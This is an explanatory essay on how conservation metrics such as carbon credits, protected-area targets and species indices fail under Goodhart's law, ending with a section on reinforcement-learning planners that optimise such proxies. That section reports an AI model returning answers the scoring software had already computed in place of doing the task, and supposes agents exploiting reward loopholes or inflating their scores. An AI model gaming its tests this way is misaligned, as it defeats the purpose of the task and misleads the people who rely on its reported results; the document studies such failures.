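| Dry days in the sparrow's marsh | Recovery of endangered birds | None of the four | Army Corps of Engineers | Moderate: drought also hurt the kites |

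The woodpecker case doesn't fit neatly because the landowners were avoiding a penalty rather than trying to raise a score. Several other cases combine mechanisms. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim argues that every failure involving several parties is really a kind of failure that one party could suffer alone, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes why somebody exploited a proxy, and the other three labels describe how the proxy's link to the goal broke.

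### Regional carbon averages

California's excess credits could come from errors in the regional averages or from developers who looked for land where those errors favoured them. A hypothetical region shows how to separate the two causes. It has four equal areas of forest. Compared with the regional average, they naturally hold 30 tonnes per acre more, 10 more, 10 less and 30 less. No owner plans to change anything, so no credit is additional.

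Only the two areas above the average can earn credits. If their owners join at random, the programme issues an average of 20 worthless credits per acre. If developers enrol only the best area, it issues 30. The formula accounts for 20 of those 30 credits, and the developers' search for the best area accounts for the other 10.

Researchers could estimate the real shares by comparing enrolled forests with a random sample of all forests that would have qualified. The published estimate of 29.4% over-crediting doesn't make this distinction. The clustering of projects in the wet part of the Southern Cascades also doesn't prove that developers searched, because forests there are more likely to qualify.

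The failure is mainly regressional, since the formula rewards favourable errors even when everyone is honest. But these errors vary with rainfall, so a developer with a map can predict them, unlike the random error in a single bird count. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of exploitation a "non-causal cobra effect", because the developer responds to an incentive by choosing among existing forests without changing any of them.

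### Remote parks

The 17% target explicitly asked for areas of particular importance for biodiversity, so officials had been told that location mattered. This makes it less likely that governments chose remote land through a causal mistake, wrongly believing that any protected hectare helps nature about equally. Reserves also reduce clearing in most countries, so protecting land has some effect on the goal.

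Political convenience is a better explanation, but the bias would be an adversarial failure only if the target had strengthened governments' preference for cheap, remote places. The timing of the bias suggests that on land the percentage was a poor metric from the start, though the target may have made the bias worse at sea.

To explain why such metrics survive, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a proxy is less likely to drift from its goal when whoever sets it is also under pressure to achieve the goal. Governments negotiate the area targets and then report their own progress, so a government that protects the wrong places can still report success.

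### Savanna maps

The map of global tree restoration potential looks like an extremal failure, because planners could use its model outside the conditions in its training data. That data came from protected areas, some of which seldom burn, but the model predicted tree cover for land that may burn often.

But the map could mislead planners even without extrapolation, because its model had no fire data. Manheim and Garrabrant call a missing factor like this an "ignored additional cause" and explain that it can add noise to a metric.

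The mapped potential is predicted tree cover minus existing tree cover, so it tends to be largest where frequent fires keep trees scarce. A planner who chooses the places with the most "potential" is therefore likely to choose places where the model is badly wrong, which is a regressional failure.

Fire records could help show which problem matters more. If the model overestimates tree cover even in protected savannas that burn often, the missing data on fire are enough to explain the error. If it is accurate there but wrong elsewhere, extrapolation is the more likely cause.

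### What the scheme leaves out

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition applies only when a proxy had a statistical link to somebody's goal and pursuing the proxy broke that link. Some failures don't meet these conditions.

Governments negotiated the definition of forest used to measure total forest area. The metric serves people interested in timber as well as those interested in wildlife, and it has always counted plantations together with natural forest. Manheim warns that a compromise metric that doesn't resolve a conflict between goals can create incoherent incentives, and that using one is often worse than doing nothing.

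In other cases, people never agreed on the goal. Fletcher (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, notes that species counts are appealing because losing species seems an obvious failure. But people who disagree about whether introduced species belong in the count will also disagree about whether an increase is a success. Braganza adds that a stated goal may be only a public justification. If a government pledges to plant trees mainly to win praise, a plantation may serve that goal well.

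A metric can also be flawed before anyone uses it as a target. In a commentary on John and colleagues, Kapeller, Puehringer and colleagues (2024) warn that the idea of proxy failure shouldn't obscure other problems with proxies. One of their examples is judging scientific publishers by profit. These companies earn margins of 20–40% partly because researchers write and review papers for free, so high profits are a poor sign of good performance even if nobody is gaming them. Similarly, the Royal Society's *Conservation isn't failing* (2026) criticises global percentage declines in wildlife for averaging very different systems and data of uneven quality, which are also faults that don't depend on anyone's incentives.

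Sometimes people discard the better parts of a target. In another commentary on John and colleagues' paper, Wendy Higgins and colleagues describe "proxy pruning", in which people rely on the most easily read evidence and overlook the rest. Barnes and colleagues report that action on the 17% target similarly focused on the percentage at the expense of the quality of reserves.

The target behind the Florida water gates had a different gap, since it covered the sparrow's nesting ground but not the marsh upstream. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical model of this kind of omission by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, several valuable features of the world each use limited resources, but the proxy measures only some of those features. Maximizing the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources that feature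 uses could raise the proxy instead.

One of Neth's examples can illustrate this with carbon and wildlife. Suppose a site scores x for carbon and y for wildlife, its true value is x + y, neither score can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Maximizing carbon alone gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of 4.25. A site that started with 3 points each for carbon and wildlife would drop from 6 to 4.25, while one that started with 2 points each would gain slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The same carbon project can therefore harm a rich woodland and improve a poor field. This result depends on wildlife competing with carbon for resources, so it needn't apply to birds that arrive once the trees grow, without needing extra resources.

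### Is this just weak enforcement?

People can apply the term "Goodhart's law" to any policy that disappoints, including one with a sound rule that nobody enforces. Barnes and colleagues avoid this by listing Goodhart's law as only one of eleven problems with percentage targets. They list paper parks and spreading the same staff over more land as two separate problems.

One test for weak enforcement is whether perfect inspection would have solved the problem. In Chile, it would have prevented much of the subsidy's harm to native forest. But most of the planting would have happened without the subsidy, so the number of subsidised hectares would still have been a poor measure of the law's effect.

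Perfect inspection would have achieved less in the American wetland programme. It could have made developers build every acre they owed, but some who complied built ponds that were poor substitutes for marshes. In California, developers could earn excess credits without breaking any rule.

Another objection is that four mechanisms, alone or combined, could explain any result. John and colleagues make the idea easier to test by stating when to expect pressure on a proxy. Someone's gains or losses must depend on the proxy, and there must be ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. Even then, other constraints may prevent failure. Pikeminnow anglers, for example, have a strong incentive to cheat, but farming the fish would cost too much. If a generous, poorly policed bounty on an animal that is cheap to raise and breeds fast ran for years without fraud, that would count against this explanation.

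### Why the mechanism matters

Different kinds of Goodhart failure can require opposite decisions. *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises that if regressional failure is the only problem, an agency should still choose the site with the highest score. If the failure is extremal, the highest-scoring site may be the worst choice, and the agency should choose one with a more moderate score.

For a causal failure, the agency needs to check that raising the proxy advances the goal before paying anyone to raise it. Keeping the measure secret may prevent some adversarial failures, but it can't correct a bird count that is high by chance. If California treated over-crediting purely as cheating, inspectors sent to the wet forests of the Southern Cascades might find real trees and correct paperwork despite the over-crediting.

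## What makes a conservation metric harder to game?

Safe harbor agreements remove a motive for gaming, and larger buffer pools insure against losses, but neither improves the metric. Other remedies change what a scheme measures, when it measures it, or how predictable the checks are.

### Targets that state an impact

Most conservation targets name an action, such as protecting land, but not what it should achieve. During negotiations over the Kunming-Montreal framework, *Setting robust biodiversity goals* (Maron, Juffe-Bignoli and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding a statement of impact to each action target. A target to protect 30% of land might then specify how much clearing the new reserves should prevent. The paper also proposed separate outcome goals for species, ecosystems and genetic diversity, so that anyone could check whether the actions would be enough to meet the goals.

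The Nature Conservancy's *Biodiversity Conservation* proposes three targets for ecosystems: no loss of irreplaceable sites, no net loss of area or integrity by 2030 relative to 2020, and a net recovery of perhaps 10% by 2050. *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* (Maron, Brownlie and colleagues, 2018) found that no-net-loss policies often have no stated baseline. Fixing the baseline at 2020 prevents a government from meeting the target by forecasting a steep decline and then allowing a slightly smaller one.

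But comparing against a fixed date doesn't measure a policy's impact. Suppose a country meets the goal by going from 1,000 square kilometres of marsh in 2020 to 1,020 in 2030. If abandoned farmland reverting to marsh would have raised the total to 1,050 without any policy, the government's policies left the country with 30 square kilometres less marsh than it would have had. The action targets therefore still need a counterfactual.

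Setting targets for impact, meaning the difference a policy makes compared with what would have happened without it, helps with causal failures and with reserves on land nobody would have cleared. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so a government would have to estimate its own impact and would have a reason to prefer a flattering estimate. For offsets, Simmonds (2019) avoids this problem by basing each developer's obligation on an overall target. For example, if a country wants a rare woodland to double in area, a developer who fells one hectare might have to create two.

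### Baselines from matched land

Estimates of impact have been used most in carbon markets, often with bad results. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 avoided-deforestation projects. Of these, 36 had reduced deforestation, but together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported.

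Developers had forecast deforestation from a reference area that their own experts selected. For one project in Peru, the reference area took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. Across the 17 projects that mapped their reference areas, those areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested, so people were more likely to clear them. This shows how an estimate of impact can itself be gamed, although it doesn't prove that anyone chose the areas dishonestly.

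The proposed remedy is to wait, then compare the project with similar land outside it over the same years. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested this method with placebos. They picked 27 areas of tropical forest that resembled carbon project sites but had no project, and treated each as if a project had started there in 2011. An accurate method should find that these imaginary projects had no effect.

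The researchers matched points in each area with points outside it that had similar slope, elevation, remoteness and forest cover history. They compared this method with three forecasts that used only information from before 2011.

| Source of the baseline | Fit with actual deforestation (1 is perfect) | Average error (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| The area's own past | 0.13 | 0.90 |
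| The surrounding region's past | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Matched land in the previous decade | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Matched land in the same decade | 0.85 | 0.48 |

All three forecasts were too low on average, which would have produced too few credits. The real developers' baselines were too high. This suggests that over-crediting came less from the difficulty of forecasting than from the freedom to choose the reference area and the model.

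Matching after the fact was the most accurate method, but it overestimated deforestation by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, a 100,000-hectare project that prevented no deforestation could still appear to save about 300 hectares a year. A more cautious approach would be to subtract the average placebo error before issuing credits.

Matching also misses differences that researchers don't measure. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested how strong these differences would have to be to explain the over-crediting, and concluded that they were unlikely to account for all of it. The three studies share several researchers, and Swinfield works for a charity that supports the development of such crediting methods, so a test by an unconnected team would be valuable.

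Verra's *VM0045 Improved Forest Management Using Dynamic Matched Baselines from National Forest Inventories* (2025) is already in use for managed forests in the United States. It compares each project with similar plots in the national forest inventory and updates the baseline as surveyors remeasure those plots. According to Verra's *VM0045 v1.1 Summary of Public Comments*, project owners don't control the plots, and nobody can change which plots are used during the crediting period.

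Comparing a project with matched plots addresses the problem with California's regional averages, but it doesn't account for an owner's private plans. Suppose a family would never log its forest, but companies log some of the plots that look identical to it on every map. The family then earns credits for doing what it always intended. The American Forest Foundation's *Dynamic baselines are the necessary future of forest carbon accounting* acknowledges this risk of adverse selection, although it supports the method.

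ACR, another carbon registry, uses the term "dynamic baseline" differently. ACR's *Project-Specific Dynamic Baselines in Improved Forest Management* describes reassessing, before each issue of credits, what the particular owner would probably have done. This can distinguish a land trust from a logging company, but it relies more on information from the owner, who benefits from a low baseline.

### Floors that can't be traded

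A single index lets a gain in one thing hide a loss in another. One remedy is to set a minimum standard for each thing that matters and not let gains elsewhere make up for a shortfall.

In the earlier example of a site where carbon and wildlife compete for resources, maximizing carbon cut a rich woodland's value from 6 to 4.25. If a rule keeps wildlife at 3 or above, carbon (x) can rise only to about 3.6, because 2^x can't exceed 20 − 2³ = 12. Maximizing carbon under this rule raises the site's total value from 6 to about 6.6.

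*Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity, and developing safeguards to accompany headline biodiversity indicators* (Bull, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) combines data from 8,950 Dutch dairy farms into an index of the share of the world's species that the sector's pressures could eliminate. Most of the damage came from clearing land to grow imported feed. Nitrogen and ammonia pollution barely affected the index, although it harms Dutch habitats and is a major political issue in the Netherlands. A dairy industry guided only by the index could therefore neglect this pollution.

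The researchers proposed separate limits, including less than 44,000 tonnes of ammonia a year and at least 62% permanent grassland. They estimated that meeting all the limits would also reduce the damage measured by the index by about 94%. That estimate partly assumes that certified soy and palm products cause no deforestation, since one of the limits requires all such feed to be certified. But the industry buys its certified soy through a "book and claim" system, so the soy the cows eat may not come from the certified farms.

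Somebody also has to decide how strict each limit should be. A nitrogen limit based on drinking-water standards would allow a surplus of about 105,000 tonnes, while one based on the health of rivers and lakes would allow only 8,700–35,000. Farmers would have a strong interest in the outcome. In one scenario, bringing the worse half of farms up to the current median would cut the damage by 48% but might reduce milk production by about 26%. The dairy company FrieslandCampina and an industry body were among the study's partners. They gave the researchers good data but also had a stake in the results.

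Minimum requirements can weaken good performance too. Manheim describes how airlines responded to a legal maximum on crews' working hours by scheduling crews close to it. Similarly, a farmer with 25% flower-rich grassland might plough some of it if the rules require only 15%. Adding more indicators also does little to prevent gaming if people can cheat on all of them in the same way.

### How much of the global agreement do indicators cover?

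The Kunming-Montreal framework's many indicators leave large gaps. In *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2025), Affinito, Butchart and colleagues divided the framework's goals and targets into 190 elements that countries could measure separately. Experts then judged how well the official indicators covered each one.

| What countries report | Elements fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
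|---|---|---|---|
| Headline indicators only | 20 (11%) | 29 (15%) | 141 (74%) |
| All required indicators | 36 (19%) | 76 (40%) | 78 (41%) |
| All required and optional indicators, with recommended breakdowns | 55 (29%) | 90 (47%) | 45 (24%) |

The required indicators cover much more than the headline ones because they include scores based on governments' answers to questions such as whether a relevant law exists. These answers are cheap to collect, but a government can score well by passing a law it doesn't enforce.

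The required indicators at least partly cover 90% of the elements in the main conservation goal, but none in the goal on sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Twenty-three elements have no indicator at all. Negotiators chose indicators largely from existing lists while they were still writing the agreement, so their choice partly reflected what people already measured.

A country can neglect an unmeasured element without worsening its official results. Measuring the missing elements would help, but each new indicator needs data, and many countries already lack the data for the required ones.

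### Paying for verified results

A funder can also refuse to pay until someone has confirmed the result. This moves the risk of failure from the buyer to the seller and removes the reward for an optimistic forecast. According to Rau and colleagues, the UK's Woodland Carbon Code lets landowners choose between credits based on predicted growth and more valuable credits issued after verification.

The main difficulty is that projects need money at the start. Avoided-deforestation projects already wait about five years for income from credits. One solution is a development impact bond, in which private investors pay for the work and a government or donor repays them if evaluators confirm the agreed result. Manheim notes that these bonds need outcomes that can be measured quickly and attributed convincingly to the project. They therefore suit a vaccination campaign better than a forest that takes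 70 years to mature.

Verifying a result doesn't help if the result is a poor proxy. Officials in Hanoi paid only for rat tails that people had handed in, but the tails didn't show whether there were fewer rats. Under payment by results, sellers can also lose income because of a drought or fire that nobody could have prevented, which may drive away communities that can't afford that risk.

### Random and undisclosed checks

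Random audits target adversarial failure. Suppose a false claim earns $10,000, auditors check 5% of claims, and cheats who are caught must return the money and pay a fine. Cheating is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $190,000, because a cheat escapes 19 times out of 20. If auditors check 25% of claims, a fine of just over $30,000 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Manheim discusses making the measure unpredictable. A scheme for restoring meadows could announce that it might count plants, bees or birds, then draw lots at the end of the season to decide which. A landowner who had helped only one of them would probably gain little. The regulator could also keep the measure secret, or decide afterwards how much weight to give each count.

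All of these methods can seem unfair. A landowner may object to losing money because of a test nobody described, and officials who choose the weights afterwards can favour their friends. Drawing lots in public prevents this. Secrets also tend to leak, since people can infer from past payments what the regulator rewards.

Manheim relies mainly on reasoning and on examples from schools and businesses, which don't show how well secrecy or random weighting would work in conservation. Random checks have a close precedent in forestry. In the northern United States, a second crew remeasures at least 4% of the national inventory's plots without seeing the first crew's figures. Remeasuring is good at catching careless measurement, but it can't detect that a scheme is measuring the wrong thing.

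### Trying to break a metric first

Some failures are predictable before a metric affects any decisions. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how they would exploit a proposed metric and then revise it. Ecologists can do something similar with models.

Nicholson and colleagues simulated how limits on bottom trawling would affect the Living Planet Index after 30 years. In the North and Baltic Seas, halving trawling raised the index by 2.7%, while stopping it completely lowered the index by 3.3%. Yet the total mass of fish and other vertebrates rose by 2.2% when trawling was halved and by 5.1% when it stopped. An official guided by the index would have chosen to halve trawling, even though stopping it increased total mass more.

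Seabirds were a large part of the reason. They made up 46% of the species in the region's index, and in the model they declined because they depended on fish that trawlers throw away. The official might still care about those seabirds, but would know why the index fell. Such a test depends on the accuracy of its model, and people with money at stake may find tricks the designers missed.

### Is a crude target better than none?

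Most of these remedies make a metric harder to explain and enforce. Anyone can understand a target of 30%, and a court can check whether a country has met it. A court would find it much harder to decide whether reserves had prevented 1,300 hectares of clearing, because two competent teams could match the land differently and reach different answers.

Simple numbers can work as conservation targets. In *Best practice mechanisms for biodiversity conservation law and policy*, Brockett, Woolaston and colleagues (2023) reviewed 128 publications and concluded that explicit targets help people hold governments to account. One example is Australia's plan to stop longline fishing boats from accidentally killing albatrosses and petrels. Deaths fell, which they attribute to measurable criteria, enforcement, regular updates and pressure from campaigners. The number of birds caught is very close to the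 harm the plan was meant to prevent, and with observers on board, a crew can lower it mainly by catching fewer birds.

A coarse index can also be good enough for choosing between policies. In Nicholson and colleagues' simulation of African reserves, the Red List Index responded weakly and sometimes rose for the wrong reasons, but it still ranked the four policies correctly, which the percentage of land protected did not.

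Manheim argues that introducing a mediocre measurement system too early is often far worse than waiting, and that managers can use a number to spot problems without attaching rewards to it. This is a good reason to keep publishing species counts without paying anyone to raise them. But waiting also does harm if governments do nothing in the meantime.

A crude target is easier to defend when it is used to motivate governments than when meeting it allows people to cause damage, because a failed offset does more harm than a failed reserve.

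## What would an AI that manages ecosystems inherit from these metrics?

AI systems already help people map forests, monitor wildlife and choose places to protect. People still make the decisions, but researchers are training programs to choose conservation actions in simulations. Such a program needs a score to maximise, and designers usually build it from familiar proxies, such as tonnes of carbon and Red List categories.

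### What the systems optimize, and who acts on the results

Many of these systems only measure or predict. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Sustainable Forestry Management*, a 2025 review, describes models that track threatened species with camera traps and satellite images. The neural network that maps natural forest is similar. Its designers optimized it to classify land correctly, and inspectors or companies decide how to act on the results.

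CAPTAIN, a program for conservation planning, also recommends which places to protect or restore. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn a higher score, called the reward. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, November 2026) tested several versions of CAPTAIN on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand. The agent could protect 17,000 cells of a map, and most of its reward came from the habitat of species at high risk of extinction. In the simulated future, 60 species were Critically Endangered without protection and five or six with it.

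These counts are the model's projections, not forecasts of how assessors would classify the species. Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend CAPTAIN to inform the people who set priorities. Turning its list of cells into reserves would require legal and political decisions that the model does not represent.

Researchers have also trained agents to manage simulated fisheries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie and Chapman, 2021) uses fishing quotas and ecological tipping points as examples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares learning methods on a fishery where the agent observes the size of the stock and chooses each harvest. Real fleets don't follow the quotas these agents set.

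### A reward for restoring undamaged land

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) extended CAPTAIN to choose land for restoration. In each of 30 steps, the agent picked 100 map cells and the simulation removed all human disturbance from them. By the end, the agent had restored about 30% of the land. The reward was a weighted sum of carbon, biodiversity and money saved. The researchers trained five agents with different weights and tested each on 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species.

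The agent rewarded for carbon but not biodiversity increased carbon by an average of 24%, and 30% of species became less threatened. The agent rewarded for biodiversity but not carbon increased carbon by 11%. With any weight on biodiversity, 71–76% of species became less threatened, even when carbon counted four times as much. So in this simulation, leaving biodiversity out of the score greatly reduced the share of species that became less threatened, and a small weight on it was enough to prevent most of that loss.

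The biodiversity reward also has a weakness, because it counts plants that would have lived in the restored cells anyway. It measures the share of each species' population that lives in those cells, and gives that share 64 times as much weight for a Critically Endangered species as for one of Least Concern.

Suppose a cell has almost no disturbance and contains 30% of a Critically Endangered plant's population. Restoring it is cheap because the simulation ties cost to disturbance. The restoration changes almost nothing on the ground, yet the agent earns the same biodiversity reward as if it had rescued those plants. A government that protects a remote mountain gets credit for its area in much the same way.

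The simulation's measure of success has a similar flaw. A species drops two risk categories once the restored cells it occupies make up at least a quarter of its natural range. An Endangered plant that tolerates disturbance could therefore become Near Threatened even if its population did not grow.

The published formulas allow these loopholes, but that doesn't prove the trained agents exploited them. The smaller carbon gain under the biodiversity reward could have arisen because the agent chose land in good condition, or because it chose places rich in rare species but poor in carbon.

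Quintero Ossa and colleagues give their agent a different reward, which compares the cells it picks with the average of those still available. They call this average a "counterfactual" baseline, but the reward compares a place with other places instead of with the same place left unprotected. In a simulation, researchers can easily make the second comparison by running the same future with and without the agent's choices, and they could build the difference into the reward.

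### Sea otters and abalone

Sea otters eat northern abalone, a large sea snail, and both species are endangered. Several research groups have used a simulation of the two, based on a 2012 ecological model, to test agents with conflicting goals. At each step the agent can introduce otters, cull them, enforce the ban on abalone poaching, split its effort between culling and enforcement, or do nothing.

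*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simulation with poaching and oil spills, whose designers rescaled otter numbers and abalone density to make them comparable. They had therefore decided, before training began, how many otters were worth a given density of abalone.

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents with three standard algorithms to maximise the sum of the two species' densities. The agents tended to increase the dominant species and neglect the weaker one. This wasn't a failure to learn, because neglecting one species can be the best way to maximise the sum if the other adds to it more easily.

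Siddique and colleagues show their otter results only in charts, but *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives numbers for the same kind of simulation. It compares an agent that maximises the sum with two designed to raise whichever species is doing worse. The paper appears to list otters first.

| What the agent tried to raise | Otters | Abalone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
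| The sum | 4 | 87 | 91 |
| The lower score, with the paper's new method | 27 | 38 | 65 |
| The lower score, with an older method | 22 | 29 | 51 |

The new method made the lower score almost seven times as high, at the cost of 29% of the sum.

Siddique and colleagues use a less extreme objective that gives extra weight to the species with the lower score. For two species,

fairness score = w × lower score + (1 − w) × higher score

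where w is more than one half. Agents trained on this objective kept the two populations more even and the smaller one larger. The researchers also tried leaving the original agents unchanged and using a second network to adjust their choices as they ran. This produced the most even populations of all, with a competitive total.

With the numbers in the table, the formula ranks 27 and 38 above 4 and 87 only if w is above about 0.68. At w = 0.6 it still ranks the lopsided result higher, so a designer could adopt a "fair" objective and get the same neglect.

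Evenness would also be a bad target by itself. Siddique and colleagues measure imbalance with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. By that measure, scores of 22 and 29 (0.14) are more balanced than scores of 27 and 38 (0.17), although both species are worse off. There is also no ecological reason for a predator and its prey to have equal scores.

A fairness objective doesn't always work, either. Siddique and colleagues also simulated a field with four crops, where one standard agent collected 700 points, nearly all from a single crop. Adjusting its choices after training raised the total to 804 but left the least-harvested crop at 0.03. Training it for fairness from the start raised that crop to 52 but cut the total to 483. With the other two algorithms, fairness training left the least-harvested crop at 0.05 or below.

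All these scores add up results over a whole run, so a species could flourish for most of it, die out near the end and still have a respectable total. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same two species, warns that introducing otters carelessly could drive the abalone extinct. Requiring the agent never to let a population fall below a set minimum would address that risk more directly than a fairer sum.

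### When more optimization makes things worse

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens as an agent pursues a flawed reward harder and harder. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't predict how often a conservation metric would fail.

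They explain the fall geometrically, as an invented example with two quantities shows. An agency's land has c points of carbon and w points of wildlife. The land's true value is c + 2w, but the agency's proxy is 2c + w, which overrates carbon. The budget limits c + w to at most 10.

Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two points of carbon for every point of wildlife. The true value rises too, and reaches 13.3 when the budget runs out at c = 6.7 and w = 3.3. After that, the agency can raise the proxy only by giving up wildlife for carbon. At c = 10 and w = 0, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to 20, but the true value has fallen to 10. The proxy was equally flawed throughout, but pursuing it lowered the true value only after the budget ran out.

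Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping optimization early, once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold. The threshold rises with the angle between the proxy and the true reward. This angle is zero when the two rank every possible behaviour the same way. In the example, the angle is 37°, so the threshold is 60% (the sine of 37°) of the initial rate of gain. The rate drops to 32% when the budget runs out, so optimization stops there, at the best point on the path. If the agency wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15°, it would set the threshold at 26% and continue until the wildlife was gone.

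In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10–44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the chosen angle, including many that further optimization would have increased.

The guarantee also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgement or another costly measure of the true goal. In conservation, people often use a proxy because they lack such a measure. The proof also assumes a finite set of situations and fixed rules for how one leads to another, which is a strong assumption for a forest in a changing climate.

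### Rare but enormous errors

Errors have a heavy tail when enormous ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived a rough limit on how selective an optimizer can be in that case before choosing higher scores becomes counterproductive. If the score's correlation with the goal is 0.9, the optimizer shouldn't pick fewer than about the top half of the options, and at 0.99, no fewer than the top 14%. To pick the top 1% safely, it needs a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, choosing the best 30% of a region's land would require a correlation of about 0.96.

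These limits assume the errors have a heavier tail than the goal and are unrelated to it. The second assumption is probably false for the global map of tree potential, which likely overestimates most in savannas that burn often, where the true potential is lowest.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. When the error and the goal both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, choosing options with higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the score becomes less informative among the top options.

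They also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Demanding ever higher scores then drives the goal to its minimum. For high thresholds, the average value of the goal is proportional to

1 / m^(b − 1)

where m is the score required and b is larger when the tail is lighter. Doubling the required score cuts the goal to a quarter if b is 3 and to a sixteenth if b is 5. So in this case a lighter tail makes things worse, the reverse of what one might expect. It is a single constructed example, but it shows that a manager needs to know where the large errors occur as well as how common they are.

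Some ecological indicators may have heavy tails. A small minority of populations largely determines the Living Planet Index, and one misclassified forest earned millions of California's carbon credits. These cases aren't conclusive, because an extreme value can be real. To find out whether the extreme values are real, researchers would have to make careful field measurements at many sites, especially those with the highest scores.

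If the errors have heavy tails, a more thorough search makes the problem worse. A country of 100,000 square kilometres contains a billion ten-metre squares, so a mapping program that badly overrates one square in a million will badly overrate a thousand. A ranger who compared 20 sites would probably never come across one of these, but an agency that asked for the thousand best squares in the country could get a list made up mostly of mistakes.

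### Which failures would carry over?

An AI that manages ecosystems would inherit official definitions most directly, because designers train and test these systems on existing data. To apply CAPTAIN to South America's Atlantic Forest, Silvestro and colleagues gave each type of land a disturbance score. Natural forest and grassland got 0, regrowing forest 0.3, plantations 0.5 and cropland 0.7. Scoring grassland as undamaged avoids the mistake of treating it as cleared forest. But the score for plantations is a judgement, and it applies equally to a eucalyptus monoculture and a more varied plantation.

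Many of the plants had no Red List assessment, so the researchers assigned them categories at random, in the same proportions as the assessed species. They also drew growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random, and repeated the analysis 30 times with new draws. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but if an agency later published only the final map, landowners and officials could not tell which priorities were based on data and which on guesses.

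An agent would also inherit the gaps in its simulation. Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried to make theirs more cautious by training it only on the worst quarter of simulated runs. But the simulation had only one climate scenario, and its disturbances were mild. Each trained agent produced the same species counts in ten tests with different disturbances, so there were no disasters to learn from. They report that the cautious training brought no improvement, though their counts are mixed, with fewer Vulnerable and Near Threatened species but two Endangered ones instead of none.

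An invented fishery shows how dangerous slow feedback can be for any manager. The stock is 500 tonnes, the sea can support 1,000, and each year the fish add 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/1,000) tonnes. A harvest of 100 tonnes a year can continue forever. With a harvest of 120, the stock falls by only about a fifth in the first five years, but it is gone in the fourteenth. Even so, the total catch from the larger harvest stays higher through year 16. An agent trained to maximise catch over ten years would therefore destroy the fishery, and reviewers might find nothing alarming after five years.

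Human managers make this mistake too, but an AI system allowed to set quotas without review could make it in thousands of places before the first bad result appeared. This is extrapolation, since the agents described here act only in simulations. Even there, the timescale can be unclear, because the 340 steps in the New Zealand simulation don't correspond to any fixed number of years.

Specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose behind it, already occurs outside conservation. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked in tests to make a program run faster, had in some cases found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that answer instead of speeding up the program. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, except in trivial cases, nobody can guarantee that a proxy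 is free of exploitable gaps.

This alone doesn't show that a conservation agent would behave the same way. A planner that can only choose cells on a map can't tamper with its scoring software, but it could still find gaps in the scoring formula, such as the reward for restoring undamaged land. An agent that also controlled the surveys or classified the land would have many more opportunities to inflate its score.

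People might also respond to the system's choices. A published list of an AI planner's priorities could alarm landowners, as the map of owl habitat did near Tucson, and monthly updates could alarm them repeatedly.

### The case for using AI anyway

Some failures would be less likely with an AI planner. It doesn't sell timber or run for election, so it has no private reason to prefer cheap, remote reserves unless its reward or data favour them. It can also compare many more combinations of places than a committee can. In the restoration simulations, CAPTAIN did substantially better than simple rules, such as choosing the cells with the most threatened species relative to their cost.

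Cheaper monitoring should also improve the proxies. An agency that can identify natural forest from satellite images has less reason to rely on total forest area. AI research offers some evidence that better measurement reduces the damage from optimization. Karwowski and colleagues note that when researchers optimized language models against an automated judge, the eventual decline was less pronounced if the judge was larger and had more training data.

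AI could also help with counterfactuals, by finding better matches for protected land or simulating what would happen without protection. But the simulations are only as good as the ecological model they use. Lapeyrolerie and Chapman see an advantage in reinforcement learning building on existing models instead of replacing them, but this also means that an agent inherits those models' mistakes.

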